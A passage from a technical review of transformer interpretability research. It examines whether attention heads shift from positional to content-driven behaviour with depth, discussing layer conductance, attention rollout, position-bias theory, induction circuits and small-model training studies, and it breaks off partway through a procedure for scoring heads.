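Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions, $\text{pos}_t$ is the average difference at position $t$ across texts, and $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average difference of text $c$ across positions. This is the same calculation as in the worked example, with positions in place of slots and texts in place of documents. The remainder contains information about individual tokens as well as noise.

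For GPT-2 and BERT, the table gives the size of the position part relative to the whole hidden state after subtracting the overall average. This ratio compares the position part and the hidden state, each in its own strongest direction, so it isn't a share of variance.

| Model | Input | After layer 3 | After layer 6 | After layer 9 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
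| BERT | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The position part of GPT-2's hidden state stays dominant through most of the layers and then shrinks sharply, which fits a late move away from position. In BERT, it grows until the middle layers and then shrinks. In Llama 2, which doesn't add position vectors to its input, the figure for this part stays close to 0.15 at nearly every layer reported. A constant position effect therefore looks unlikely in GPT-2 and BERT, although a head's attention can depend little on a large part of the hidden state or heavily on a small one.

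Song and Zhong also split the logits of individual heads this way, combining the text average and the remainder into one content part. In their examples, the position–position term accounts for attention to neighbouring tokens, and the content–content term accounts for attention to identical tokens. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position–position term was largest at the current token for over 80% of positions. Such heads were especially common in the early layers, but these figures don't measure how strongly the term affected attention compared with content.

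Comparing the variances of these terms in every head would come closer to the ratio that Yi and colleagues proposed. It would still tend to overstate content in deep layers, because $\text{pos}_t$ contains only what texts share at a given position. If a model tracks which sentence a token is in, that information differs between texts at the same position, so most of it would be counted as content.

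## Measuring which positions drive the prediction at each layer

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) found that, in four language models, the most recent words had a larger share of the influence on the prediction in deeper layers, and nearly all of it in the last one. This looks inconsistent with deep layers attending more by content, since we might then expect their influence to come from wherever the relevant words are. But influence on the prediction is different from attention, and much of this rise would occur whether heads followed position or content.

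### How layer conductance works

Rahimi and colleagues didn't use attention weights, because a token can receive a large weight and still have little effect on the output. They used conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced to measure how much of a prediction passes through each part of a hidden layer. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a baseline input that carries no information, such as one where every token vector is zero.
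2. Move from the baseline to the real input in small steps.
3. At each step, record how much each entry of the layer's hidden states changes. Multiply this by the effect that a small change in the entry has on the output score of the predicted word.
4. Add up the products over all the steps to get the entry's conductance.
5. Add up the conductances of all the entries at one position, and divide by the total for the layer.

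If $f$ is the output score, $h_{\ell,s}$ is the hidden state at position $s$ in layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, the conductance before the final division is

$$C_\ell(s) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s}} \cdot \frac{d h_{\ell,s}}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

For example, if an entry rises from 0 to 2 and each unit adds 1.5 to the output score, its conductance is 3. The small steps matter because an effect can level off. If the output is $2x$ up to a maximum of 1, then at $x = 1$ a small change in $x$ has no effect, although $x$ produced the whole output. Adding up the effects of small steps from 0 to 1 gives the correct total of 1.

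In every layer, the conductances add up to the difference between the output scores for the real input and the baseline. Because every layer divides the same total, the layers are easy to compare. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) gives an equivalent form that takes less computation.

The formula printed by Rahimi and colleagues instead calculates each input token's influence by summing over all its paths through the layer. By the chain rule, this sum always equals the token's total effect on the output, so the formula would give the same profile in every layer. The reported profiles change sharply with depth, so they must describe the hidden states at each position.

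Conductance can also be negative, which makes the shares harder to interpret. If two positions contribute 5 and −1, dividing by the total of 4 gives shares of 1.25 and −0.25.

### Moving a window of ten words through a text

Some kinds of word tend to appear in particular places, such as "the" at the start of a sentence. To separate the effect of position from the effect of the words, Rahimi and colleagues moved a ten-word window through each text, one word at a time, so that each word entered at the tenth position and left from the first. They excluded words near the ends of the text so that every remaining word had occupied all ten positions. Averaging over these words gave a profile of influence by position.

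The paper used two stories, three Wikipedia articles and three scientific abstracts, each 310 to 957 words long. The models were GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and GPT-Neo 2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each. The paper describes all four as using learned position vectors, but Phi-2 and Llama 3 use RoPE, so the results cover both designs.

The recency share is the fraction of a layer's influence that comes from the last two of the ten positions. It would be 0.2 if every position had equal influence. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 in the early layers and rose steadily with depth, until the final position had all the influence in the last layer. The first two positions had a small extra influence, which weakened with depth. In GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Llama 3, the first or second position stood out in many layers, possibly because of attention sinks. In Phi-2, the start of the window stood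 out only in the last few layers.

Within each layer, the profiles were nearly the same for every text, with an average correlation above 0.99, even when the comparison included a story with its words in random order. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the profile comes from the model and not from the location of meaningful words. They found similar results in a test on two stories that used 50-word windows and the smaller Llama 3.2 1B instead of Llama 3 8B.

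This is good evidence of a stable average pattern, but content may still matter in individual windows. A relevant word may be two positions back in one window and seven in the next, so averaging over hundreds of windows mostly hides its effect.

Two profiles can also correlate highly just because the same position dominates both. For example, one profile might have 0.06 at each of the first five positions, 0.03 at each of the next four and 0.58 at the last, while another has 0.03 at each of the first five, 0.06 at each of the next four and 0.61 at the last. They rank the first nine positions in opposite orders, but their correlation is 0.985.

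The profiles differed somewhat between kinds of word. In early layers, function words such as "the" and "of" had more of their influence at recent positions, while content words such as nouns and verbs had more of theirs at the start of the window. Rahimi and colleagues shuffled the word-type labels 1,000 times to check whether chance could explain the difference, and counted it only at depths where all four models agreed. The first version of the paper had instead reported that early layers gave content words more weight at every position.

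The distinction between word types can fade with depth even if attention shifts towards content, because a deep hidden state no longer represents only the word at its position. The type of that word is therefore a weaker guide to the information there.

### Why recent positions gain influence with depth

A model that generates text predicts the next word from the hidden state at the final position. In the last layer, changing any other hidden state has no effect on the prediction, so the final position must have all the conductance. This would be true even if every head in the model attended purely by content.

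The causal mask also pushes the recency share upward in the layers below, because information can move only from earlier positions to later ones. If each layer just computed weighted averages of the hidden states below it, anything that passed through one of the last two positions would stay in those positions in every later layer. Their share of the influence could then never fall with depth, whatever determined the weights. Real layers are more complicated, and negative conductances can make the share fall, but we should still expect a steady rise in any model with a causal mask.

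A small example shows how influence by position can differ from the influence of the original words. An imaginary model with two layers reads "Marie was born" and predicts the next word. For now, it has no residual connections, so each hidden state is just an average of the ones below, with these weights:

| Layer and position | From the first position | From the second | From the third |
|---|---|---|---|
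| Layer 1, "Marie" | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "was" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "born" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, "born" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

"Marie" reaches the prediction by three routes, one through each position in layer 1. Its total share of the prediction is 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.61. The next table gives the share that passes through each position at each stage.

| Stage | First position | Second position | Third position |
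|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| After layer 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last position's share rises from 0.24 to 0.30 to 1, although most of the information behind the prediction came from the first word. The second layer attends mainly to the position of "was", but 80% of the information at that position came from "Marie".

The table would be the same whether the second layer's head always attended to the previous token or attended to "was" because that position held information about a person. The recency that Rahimi and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a shift to content-driven attention, a shift away from it, or no change. They similarly attribute the recency to later positions having already gathered the context that deep layers need.

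In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to trace hidden states back to the input and found that self-attention in real models also strongly mixes each token's contribution with those of its context. They could still recover the original token by applying a learned linear map to the hidden state and looking up the nearest token vector.

### Attention rollout

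The calculation for "Marie was born" is a simple form of attention rollout, which estimates how much each input token contributes to a deep hidden state. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention of all the heads in a layer, mix it with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiply the results across layers:

$$R^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad P = R^{(L)} \cdots R^{(2)} R^{(1)}$$

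The entry $P_{ij}$ is the estimated share of input token $j$ in the final hidden state at position $i$. Adding residual connections to the example changes the result considerably:

| Method | "Marie" | "was" | "born" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Half from the residual connection | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. The model has six layers and no causal mask. They estimated each word's importance by replacing the word with an "unknown" marker and measuring how much the probability of the right answer changed. The table gives the average rank correlation with this importance over 2,000 sentences.

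| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Raw attention indicated the important words fairly well only in the first layer, where each position still represents its own word. In the examples Abnar and Zuidema examined, attention above the third layer was almost uniform. The model still got 96% of its answers right, so important information had probably already spread across positions.

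Rollout doesn't always work this well. In a small version of BERT trained to judge sentiment, both rollout and raw attention had a correlation of only about 0.1 with a gradient-based importance score. Rollout also ignores the feed-forward networks and, unlike norm-weighted attention, the lengths of the value vectors.

### Theories of position bias

Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours the first tokens in models with a causal mask. Even uniform attention has this effect. In a text of three tokens without residual connections, the last position contains the following shares of each token:

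| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The first position can attend only to itself, so it never takes in information from other tokens. Every later position takes in some of the first token at each layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that, under certain limits on the size of the weights, the first token's share approaches 1 as layers accumulate, regardless of the text. The proof relies on the softmax giving every allowed token a positive attention weight.

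A penalty on distance, as in ALiBi, works against this. If the penalty is $m$ per token, the theory predicts that after about $t$ layers the most influential token will be roughly

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

tokens back. With $m = 0.5$, this is about 18 tokens after 12 layers and 37 after 24. Each layer favours nearby tokens, but the stack as a whole draws on more distant ones as it gets deeper.

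This is compatible with the growing recency in Rahimi and colleagues' profiles because rollout works forward from the input to estimate which tokens have reached a deep position, while conductance works back from the output to measure which positions in a layer still affect it. In the example with uniform attention, 79% of the final hidden state comes from the first token, yet all the conductance in the last layer is at the third position.

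The theory of collapse onto the first token omits residual connections. Herasimchyk and colleagues add them with a different strength in each layer:

$$R^{(\ell)} = (1-\lambda_\ell)\,I + \lambda_\ell A^{(\ell)}$$

Here $\lambda_\ell$ is the strength of attention relative to the residual connection. They estimate $\lambda_\ell$ from the sizes of the attention output and of the hidden states before and after that output is added. In their theory, the profiles are often U-shaped because the causal mask moves influence towards early tokens, while strong residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens move it towards recent ones.

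Residual connections alone don't prevent the collapse. If $\lambda_\ell$ is 0.1 in every layer, an infinitely deep model still collapses onto the first token, only more slowly. It doesn't collapse if the sum of the $\lambda_\ell$ is finite, as when each is half the one before. Real models have a finite number of layers, so the question is how far they move toward collapse.

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the theory with ten models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, using up to three collections of text, for 30 comparisons. They measured each input token's influence by how strongly a small change in its vector affected the probability of the predicted word. They defined the error as the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text's length. The error was 0.62 when the theory included only attention, 0.60 when it also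 included the residual connection with a fixed weight of one half, and 0.09 when that weight was set separately for each layer.

The prediction for the ALiBi models set the content part of every attention logit to zero and kept only the mask, the distance penalties and the measured residual strengths. Its error for Falcon 7B was still only 0.03. But it predicted the average over 1,000 texts, where the effects of relevant words in different places largely cancel out, as they do in the window experiment. A model could match this average and still attend strongly based on content in each text.

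Training data can affect the profile too. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* describes small attention-only networks trained to find the right label among eight examples. When the training data favoured no position, deeper networks still favoured early examples more strongly. A U-shaped accuracy profile appeared only when the right answer was usually at one of the two ends during training.

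### Is attention an explanation?

The choice to measure conductance instead of attention reflects an older dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that the weights often don't. They mainly studied a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, then combines the results into a prediction using a single attention layer.

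They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, highly weighted words should also be important by other measures. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, τ between attention and a gradient measure was 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from mixing information between words, as it does in deep transformer layers.

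Jain and Wallace also found that changing the attention weights often didn't change the prediction, though they had expected it to. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but they found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction essentially unchanged. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second argument. The model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights inserted after training don't show what another trained model would do. The model reduces a film review of about 179 tokens to one number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights give the same answer. In their view, attention can provide one explanation without being the only possible one.

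They also checked whether each task needed attention. On one set of news articles, holding all attention weights equal lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights there is a weak test of whether attention explains predictions.

In another test, they trained whole models to make nearly the same predictions with different attention weights. They then gave those weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately. If the alternative weights were as meaningful as the originals, they should have helped this model just as much. The table gives the simpler model's F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where higher is better.

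| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anemia records | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were much more useful than the alternative weights on three of the four tasks, which is good evidence that the original weights weren't arbitrary. The alternative weights worked equally well on the anemia records, so whether they are a credible rival explanation depends on the task.

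*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned simple recurrent classifiers with one attention mechanism. The results therefore don't carry over directly to transformers.

The dispute is also about how attention affects the output, while the claim about depth is about what determines the attention. So Jain and Wallace's results don't refute a shift towards content-driven attention, but they are a reason not to assume that such a shift changes what predictions depend on.

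### Different weights with the same output

Brunner and colleagues showed mathematically why different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with one-dimensional value vectors of 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give an output of 2, as do weights of 0, 1 and 0, so we can't infer the weights from the head's output alone.

This can happen whenever a text is long enough. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) shows that the weights are identifiable if the text has no more tokens than the value vector has entries. In GPT-2 small, each value vector has 64 entries, and many ordinary paragraphs have more than 64 tokens. The paper proposes longer value vectors as a remedy.

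Brunner and colleagues' remedy, effective attention, removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In the example, both sets of weights become about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, which still give an output of 2. But they add up to only 0.86, so they are no longer shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) identifies this as the method's main drawback.

This doesn't prevent a test of whether a head follows position or content, because the researcher can read the weights directly instead of inferring them from the output. But some of the variation in the weights between texts could lie in the part that has no effect, so a head could look more content-driven in a deep layer without passing on different information.

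### Attention and known causes

In language, researchers rarely know which words a prediction should depend on, so what attention reveals is hard to check. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, avoided this problem with simulated time series. They chose which past values caused each new value, trained transformers to forecast the series, and tried to recover those causes from the models.

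Attention scores recovered the causes fairly well in one-layer transformers but revealed little about them in deeper ones. Tracing the deeper models' predictions back to the inputs with gradients recovered the causes accurately, so these models had still learned them. On the nonlinear and long-range data, this gradient method was more accurate with deeper models than with shallow ones.

Mixing is again the likely reason. In a deeper model, a value may reach the prediction through several other positions, so attention to its original position can be low even if the value is an important cause of the prediction.

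## Small models trained from scratch: why position might come first

Measurements of trained language models can show that early heads follow position more often than late ones, but not why. The cause is easier to study in small models because researchers can choose what a task requires and follow each step of the computation. One possible explanation from this work is that some content matching only works after a positional head in an earlier layer has prepared the information.

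### The induction circuit

The best-known example is the induction circuit, described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). An induction head in this circuit uses the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In the text A B C D A, the previous-token head copies the first A into the hidden state at B. The induction head's query at the last A matches that copy, so the head attends to B and raises B's score as the next token.

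The table shows the induction head's attention from the last A, assuming that a match adds 5 to the attention logit and all other logits are 0.

| Position | Token | Preceding token, copied by the first head | Induction head's logit | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.97 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.01 |
| 4 | D | C | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5 | A | D | 0 | 0.01 |

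In this circuit, the positional step has to come first. Before that step, the key at B contains information only about B, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that B and the second A share no information at that point. A head could match the second A to the first A without the positional step, but it would copy A instead of B.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E et al., 2024) proves that a two-layer model with one head per layer and no feed-forward networks can implement the circuit. The first layer's query and key matrices are zero, so its attention depends only on distance, with a penalty of $p$ for each further token. This gives the previous token a share of about $1 - e^{-p}$, which is 0.63 for $p = 1$ and 0.993 for $p = 5$. The second layer has no distance penalty and attends only by matching content. The circuit's error is at most a constant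 times $e^{-p}$, however long the text is.

This is the simplest form of the claimed order, a positional layer followed by a content-driven one. The proof shows that such a model can do the task, but not that training must produce it or that other arrangements would fail.

A one-layer transformer fails at the induction heads task unless it is very large (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024, *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*). Their proof uses a text in which every second token is an arbitrary 0 or 1, and the tokens in between determine which of these bits the model has to return. In a one-layer model, each bit's attention logit and value depend only on the bit and its position, so the bits contribute the same few sums to the output whichever bit the model has to return. Those sums would therefore have to encode all the bits.

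With one layer, the product of the number of heads, the vector length and the bits of precision must grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the vector length can stay fixed, and the precision only needs to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. But this result doesn't determine what each of the two layers has to do.

### Matching content before position

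Another kind of induction circuit does the content match first. A set of exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on how transformers work internally, calls it the pointer arithmetic version. In the text A B C D A, a first head matches the last A to the earlier A and copies the earlier token's position vector, which represents position 1. A head in a later layer shifts that position forward by one and attends to position 2, which holds B.

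This version requires position vectors in the hidden states, as in GPT-2. RoPE rotates only queries and keys, so a head's values contain no explicit position to copy. The order of the two steps can therefore depend on how the model encodes position. The second head is also positional but would look content-driven in a block-swap test.

The standard induction circuit requires only that the previous-token head be in an earlier layer than the induction head. In a 12-layer model, the two heads would work as well in layers 8 and 9 as in layers 1 and 2. A duplicate-token head doesn't depend on an earlier head, so it can match content in the first layer. The circuit therefore explains why some positional heads would come before some content-driven ones, which fits the weakest version of the claim, but not why a whole model would switch at one depth.

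### The order in which heads develop during training

Position also tends to come first during training, though order in training is different from order across layers. Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 models through training and tested their heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where a head can't rely on familiar phrases. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, early in training. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens.

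Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause this improvement by removing them from small models, which greatly reduced the improvement. They also changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, and the timing of the improvement shifted to match. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational.

Wang and colleagues studied this shift in a two-layer model trained on a task that mixed two rules. One rule predicts the next token from the last three tokens, which a model can find by attending at fixed distances. The other requires an induction head. The model first partly learned the fixed-distance rule, made little progress on the induction rule for a while, and then learned the induction rule quickly.

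Wang and colleagues attribute the delay partly to how the parameters enter the attention logit. The logit depends on the product of query and key weights, while the distance penalty enters directly. If a query weight and a key weight are both 0.01, raising one of them by 0.01 changes their product by only 0.0001. Raising the distance penalty by 0.01 changes the logit by at least 0.01 for any token more than one step back. The model therefore learns content matching very slowly when the query and key weights are small. The other cause is how much of the task each rule accounts for.

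The first layer can also change its role during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) removed the direct effect of first-layer heads on the output while leaving the second layer's attention and values unchanged. Early in training, the first-layer heads directly improved predictions. By the end, removing their direct effect lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, because the second-layer induction heads were producing the correct predictions. Those induction heads still depend on the first layer, so measuring only direct effects on the output would make the first layer look nearly useless.

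### How early can a model select by content?

*When Does Content-Based Routing Work?* (Basu, 2026) studied how many layers of preparation, if any, content matching needs. It used a router, a component that chooses which tokens get more computation. The router compares pairs of tokens with queries and keys, as an attention head does. In each 512-token text, it had to find a second copy of a given token at least 200 tokens away, despite similar-looking pairs nearby.

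The table shows how often it selected the right place, depending on what processed the text beforehand.

| Input to the router | Precision |
|---|---|
| Raw token vectors | 1.2% |
| One transformer layer | 98.4% |
| Recurrent layers reading in one direction | 2.2% |
| Recurrent layers reading in both directions | 99.5% |
| Pythia-1B, a trained language model, left unchanged | 35.0% |
| Pythia-1B with one trained attention layer on top | 99.4% |

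On raw token vectors, precision never exceeded 2.5%, no matter how long training lasted. After one transformer layer, selection was nearly perfect, and adding up to three more layers did not improve it. This suggests that content-driven selection can begin in a model's second layer. If content-driven heads are more common much deeper in large models, it is probably not because simple matching needs many layers of preparation.

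A first-layer head could still match content, even though the router failed on raw vectors. Two copies of a token have the same raw vector, so a head with equal query and key matrices could match them, as duplicate-token heads do. In Basu's experiments, an index that looks up exact tokens, with no learned parameters, reached 90.9%, so the information was available in the raw text but the router didn't learn to use it. On a second matching task, the router reached about 26% with raw vectors and 100% after one transformer layer.

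The successful transformer layer may have been content-driven. In Basu's explanation, this layer compares the tokens and writes the result into their hidden states, where the router can read it. If so, the experiment is an example of content matching in the first layer rather than of a positional layer preparing for later content matching. Recurrent layers also succeeded, so the preparation doesn't have to involve attention.

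Training was also unusually favourable because it gave the router the correct position as a direct target, whereas a language model's heads learn only from errors in the predicted word. The task was to find an identical token. When the match depended on meaning instead, precision in initial experiments was only 0.6–11%. Matching by meaning may need more layers, which could be another reason some content-driven heads appear late, but Basu didn't test how precision on that task changes with depth.

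### The number task and the letter task

In their 2026 training study, Urrutia and colleagues tested more directly how the task affects the order of heads. They trained a 12-layer model with RoPE and one head per layer, once on a number task and once on a letter task. Both tasks require following one to four links back through a sequence, but the links work differently.

In the number task, each number says how many places to go back. For example, in

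k m p 3 1 2

the last number leads two places back to 3, and the 3 leads three places back to k, which is the answer. In the letter task, the second letter of each pair names the first letter of another pair. In

k4 m1 p7 bk cm db

the last pair leads to bk, and bk leads to k4.

A model can solve the first example one link per layer, starting from the far end. In one layer, the head copies k to the position of the 3. In the next layer, the head attends two places back from the final token, to the position that now holds k. As in the one-layer index and retrieval tasks, counting back needs a positional head, while matching letters needs a symbolic one.

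According to the block-swap scores, the trained models relied on both positional and symbolic heads for the number task, but only on symbolic heads for the letter task. The table shows how this varied with depth by giving each layer's typical rotation speed in radians per token, with layers counted from 0.

| Layer | Number task | Letter task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.087 |
| 1–3 | 0.87 | 0.003–0.012 |
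| 4 | 0.27 | 0.004 |
| 5–11 | 0.004–0.006 | 0.003–0.005 |

The number model shows the expected shift, from fast rotation in the first few layers to slow rotation in the rest. The letter model uses fairly slow rotation from the first layer. The two models have the same architecture and their tasks have the same form, so changing what the links depend on was enough to remove the shift.

However, once the answer has reached the last token, the late symbolic heads in the number model mostly preserve it until the output rather than look up related content. Urrutia and colleagues show that either kind of head could do this, so the task doesn't explain why training produced symbolic ones. Gemma 7B, by contrast, has a head in its last layer that attends to the current token using fast rotation.

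The letter task also makes positional heads less necessary, because each pair is a single token. The vector for "db" can link its two letters before any attention. If "d" and "b" were separate tokens, a head would probably have to combine them first, as the previous-token head does in the induction circuit. Tokenization could therefore affect whether a model needs positional heads in its early layers.

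During training, heads did not emerge in layer order. In the number model, positional heads became clearly positional one after another, and the model learned to follow one link, then two, three and four. The symbolic heads that carry the answer forward developed early enough to support each step, so positional heads did not simply come first. In the letter model, the last head to develop was in layer 11. Every question depended on it, so the model learned to follow one, two, three and four links at nearly the same time.

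### Longer sequences

The models were trained on sequences of 17 tokens. When Urrutia and colleagues added irrelevant tokens at the start, the letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to a length of 850 tokens. The number model almost entirely failed on longer sequences, although the added tokens didn't change how many places back it had to go.

Their explanation is based on the gap between the highest and second-highest attention logits. A positional head with one rotating pair places every distance at some angle on a circle. As the number of tokens $n$ grows, some wrong distance must fall close to the right one, so the gap is at most

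$$\frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}$$

That is about 0.07 for 17 tokens and 0.002 for 100. A content-matching head with slow rotation loses its gap more gradually, and one without rotation doesn't lose it at all.

The theory is only a rough guide to the trained models, which have many rotating pairs. With the rotation speed taken from the letter model, the theory's limit for a content-matching head reaches zero at around 290 tokens, yet the model still worked well at 850.

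They also gave one-link versions of the tasks to three commercial language models, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Each cell gives the share of correct answers on the number task, then on the letter task.

| Sequence length | GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.55 / 0.87 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.45 / 0.99 | 0.23 / 0.96 | 0.15 / 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.08 / 0.85 | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.06 / 0.86 |
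| 300 | 0.06 / 0.40 | 0.04 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.80 |

Accuracy fell much faster on the number task. But Urrutia and colleagues kept only models that scored at least 85% on the letter task at length 16 and did not filter on the number task, so the comparison is biased towards the letter task. The steep fall within each model is more convincing than the difference between the tasks at any one length. The experiment measured answers, not attention, so it gives no evidence of which heads the models used or in which layers.

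### The training objective

How a model is trained can also determine whether it learns a positional step followed by a content match. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave small models a list of connections between points, followed by an end point and a start point, and had them output the path between the two. Some models were trained the usual way, to predict the next token, and others to predict several future tokens at once.

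With two possible paths of five points each, models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy, no better than guessing between the paths. Models trained to predict even one additional token reached 100% with enough examples.

In a simplified two-layer version, the more successful model worked backwards. Its first layer attended to the end point, which was always in the same place in the prompt, and its second layer used this to find the connection leading there. The model trained on next-token prediction didn't learn to do this, although it had the same layers and task. Huang and colleagues found that predicting further ahead gives the first layer a separate training signal, so it can learn its part before the second layer works.

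### A switch that depends on the amount of data

Cui and colleagues found an abrupt change from positional to semantic attention in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. The change happens as the amount of training data grows. Their model has only one attention layer, so it can't show a shift across layers.

The model learns to imitate a target attention pattern that mixes content and position:

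$$T = (1-\omega)\,S(x) + \omega A$$

Here $S(x)$ is an attention matrix that depends only on the tokens, $A$ is a fixed matrix that depends only on their positions, and $\omega$ is the share of the target that comes from $A$. In the main example, each text has two tokens and $\omega$ is 0.3. If $S(x)$ gives the first token weights of 0.9 on itself and 0.1 on the other token, and $A$ gives it 0.6 and 0.4, then the first token's target weight on itself is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81.

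Cui and colleagues calculated which weights give the lowest training loss as both the number of examples $n$ and the length of the token vectors $d$ become very large. The result depends on the ratio $\alpha = n/d$. They found two relevant solutions, one positional and one semantic. In the positional solution, the learned weights line up with the position vectors and not with the direction that determines the target's content part. The semantic solution is the reverse.

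The positional solution has the lower loss below a critical ratio $\alpha_c$, and the semantic solution has the lower loss above it. The best solution therefore switches abruptly at $\alpha_c$, even though the loss of each solution changes smoothly. The positional solution probably does better below $\alpha_c$ because every example contains the same position vectors, whereas the model has to estimate the $d$ unknown entries of the content direction from varying tokens. The critical ratio generally rises with $\omega$, because a larger $\omega$ makes the content part of the target weaker and harder to detect.

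In the main example, when data was scarce, a simple model with one learned weight for each pair of positions made smaller errors than the attention layer, so the layer's positional solution wasn't the best way to use position. The attention layer overtook the simple model only after switching to the semantic solution, and in some cases only with more data than the switch required.

Ordinary training might not show the switch at $\alpha_c$, because the theory identifies the lowest-loss solution, which training may not find. Cui and colleagues reached the semantic solution in their experiments by starting the model at the target's own content weights, which wouldn't be available when training a real model. From random starting weights, training could reach the positional or the semantic solution, or get stuck at a different one.

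## How to test for the shift in another model

The number and letter tasks led to different sequences of heads in the same architecture, so one model's layer profile is a poor guide to another's. A researcher can measure a new model if its weights are open, because the test only requires reading its queries, keys and attention weights and changing some of them.

### Choosing the claim and the prompts

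Each version of the claim needs its own statistic, so the researcher should choose the version before looking at any scores. For the weakest version, the statistic is the share of content-driven heads in the deeper half of the model minus the share in the shallower half. For the stronger version, it is the largest drop in the share of content-driven heads from one layer to the next. A switch, such as the threshold Yi and colleagues propose for their variance ratio, also requires most of the change to happen around one layer.

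The cut-off for calling a head content-driven should also be set in advance. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) set its cut-off this way for six layers of Gemma 4 31B. It counted a head as having a single function, such as attending to the previous token, if the head scored more than 1.5 times the average for those layers, and 38 of 192 heads did.

A relative cut-off would distort a comparison between depths if it were based on a separate average for each group of layers. If the average content score were 0.2 in early layers and 0.5 in late ones, a cut-off of 1.5 times the average would be 0.3 in early layers and 0.75 in late ones. A head scoring 0.4 would then count as content-driven only in an early layer. Using the same absolute cut-off for all layers avoids this.

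The prompts should vary content and position independently, with every item appearing in every slot and every slot being asked about equally often. With four items, four rotated orders put each item in each slot once, and asking about each item in each order gives 16 prompts. Rotation keeps most neighbouring items together, so some random orders are also useful. The set should include prose, code and conversation as well as lists, because a head's score can change with the prompt.

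Swapped blocks should have the same number of tokens. Urrutia and colleagues allow for unequal blocks by moving the block boundaries after a swap, but the text between the blocks still shifts. If a 6-token block trades places with a later 10-token block, everything between them moves four tokens closer to the final token.

### Scoring every head

Block swaps change the query as well as the keys from the second layer on. In a model with RoPE, the researcher can avoid this by moving key vectors within one layer:

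1. Run the model on a prompt, choose a query token, and store its query and all earlier keys before rotation.
2. Calculate the logit $\ell_{kj}$ that each key $k$ would receive at each earlier position $j$.
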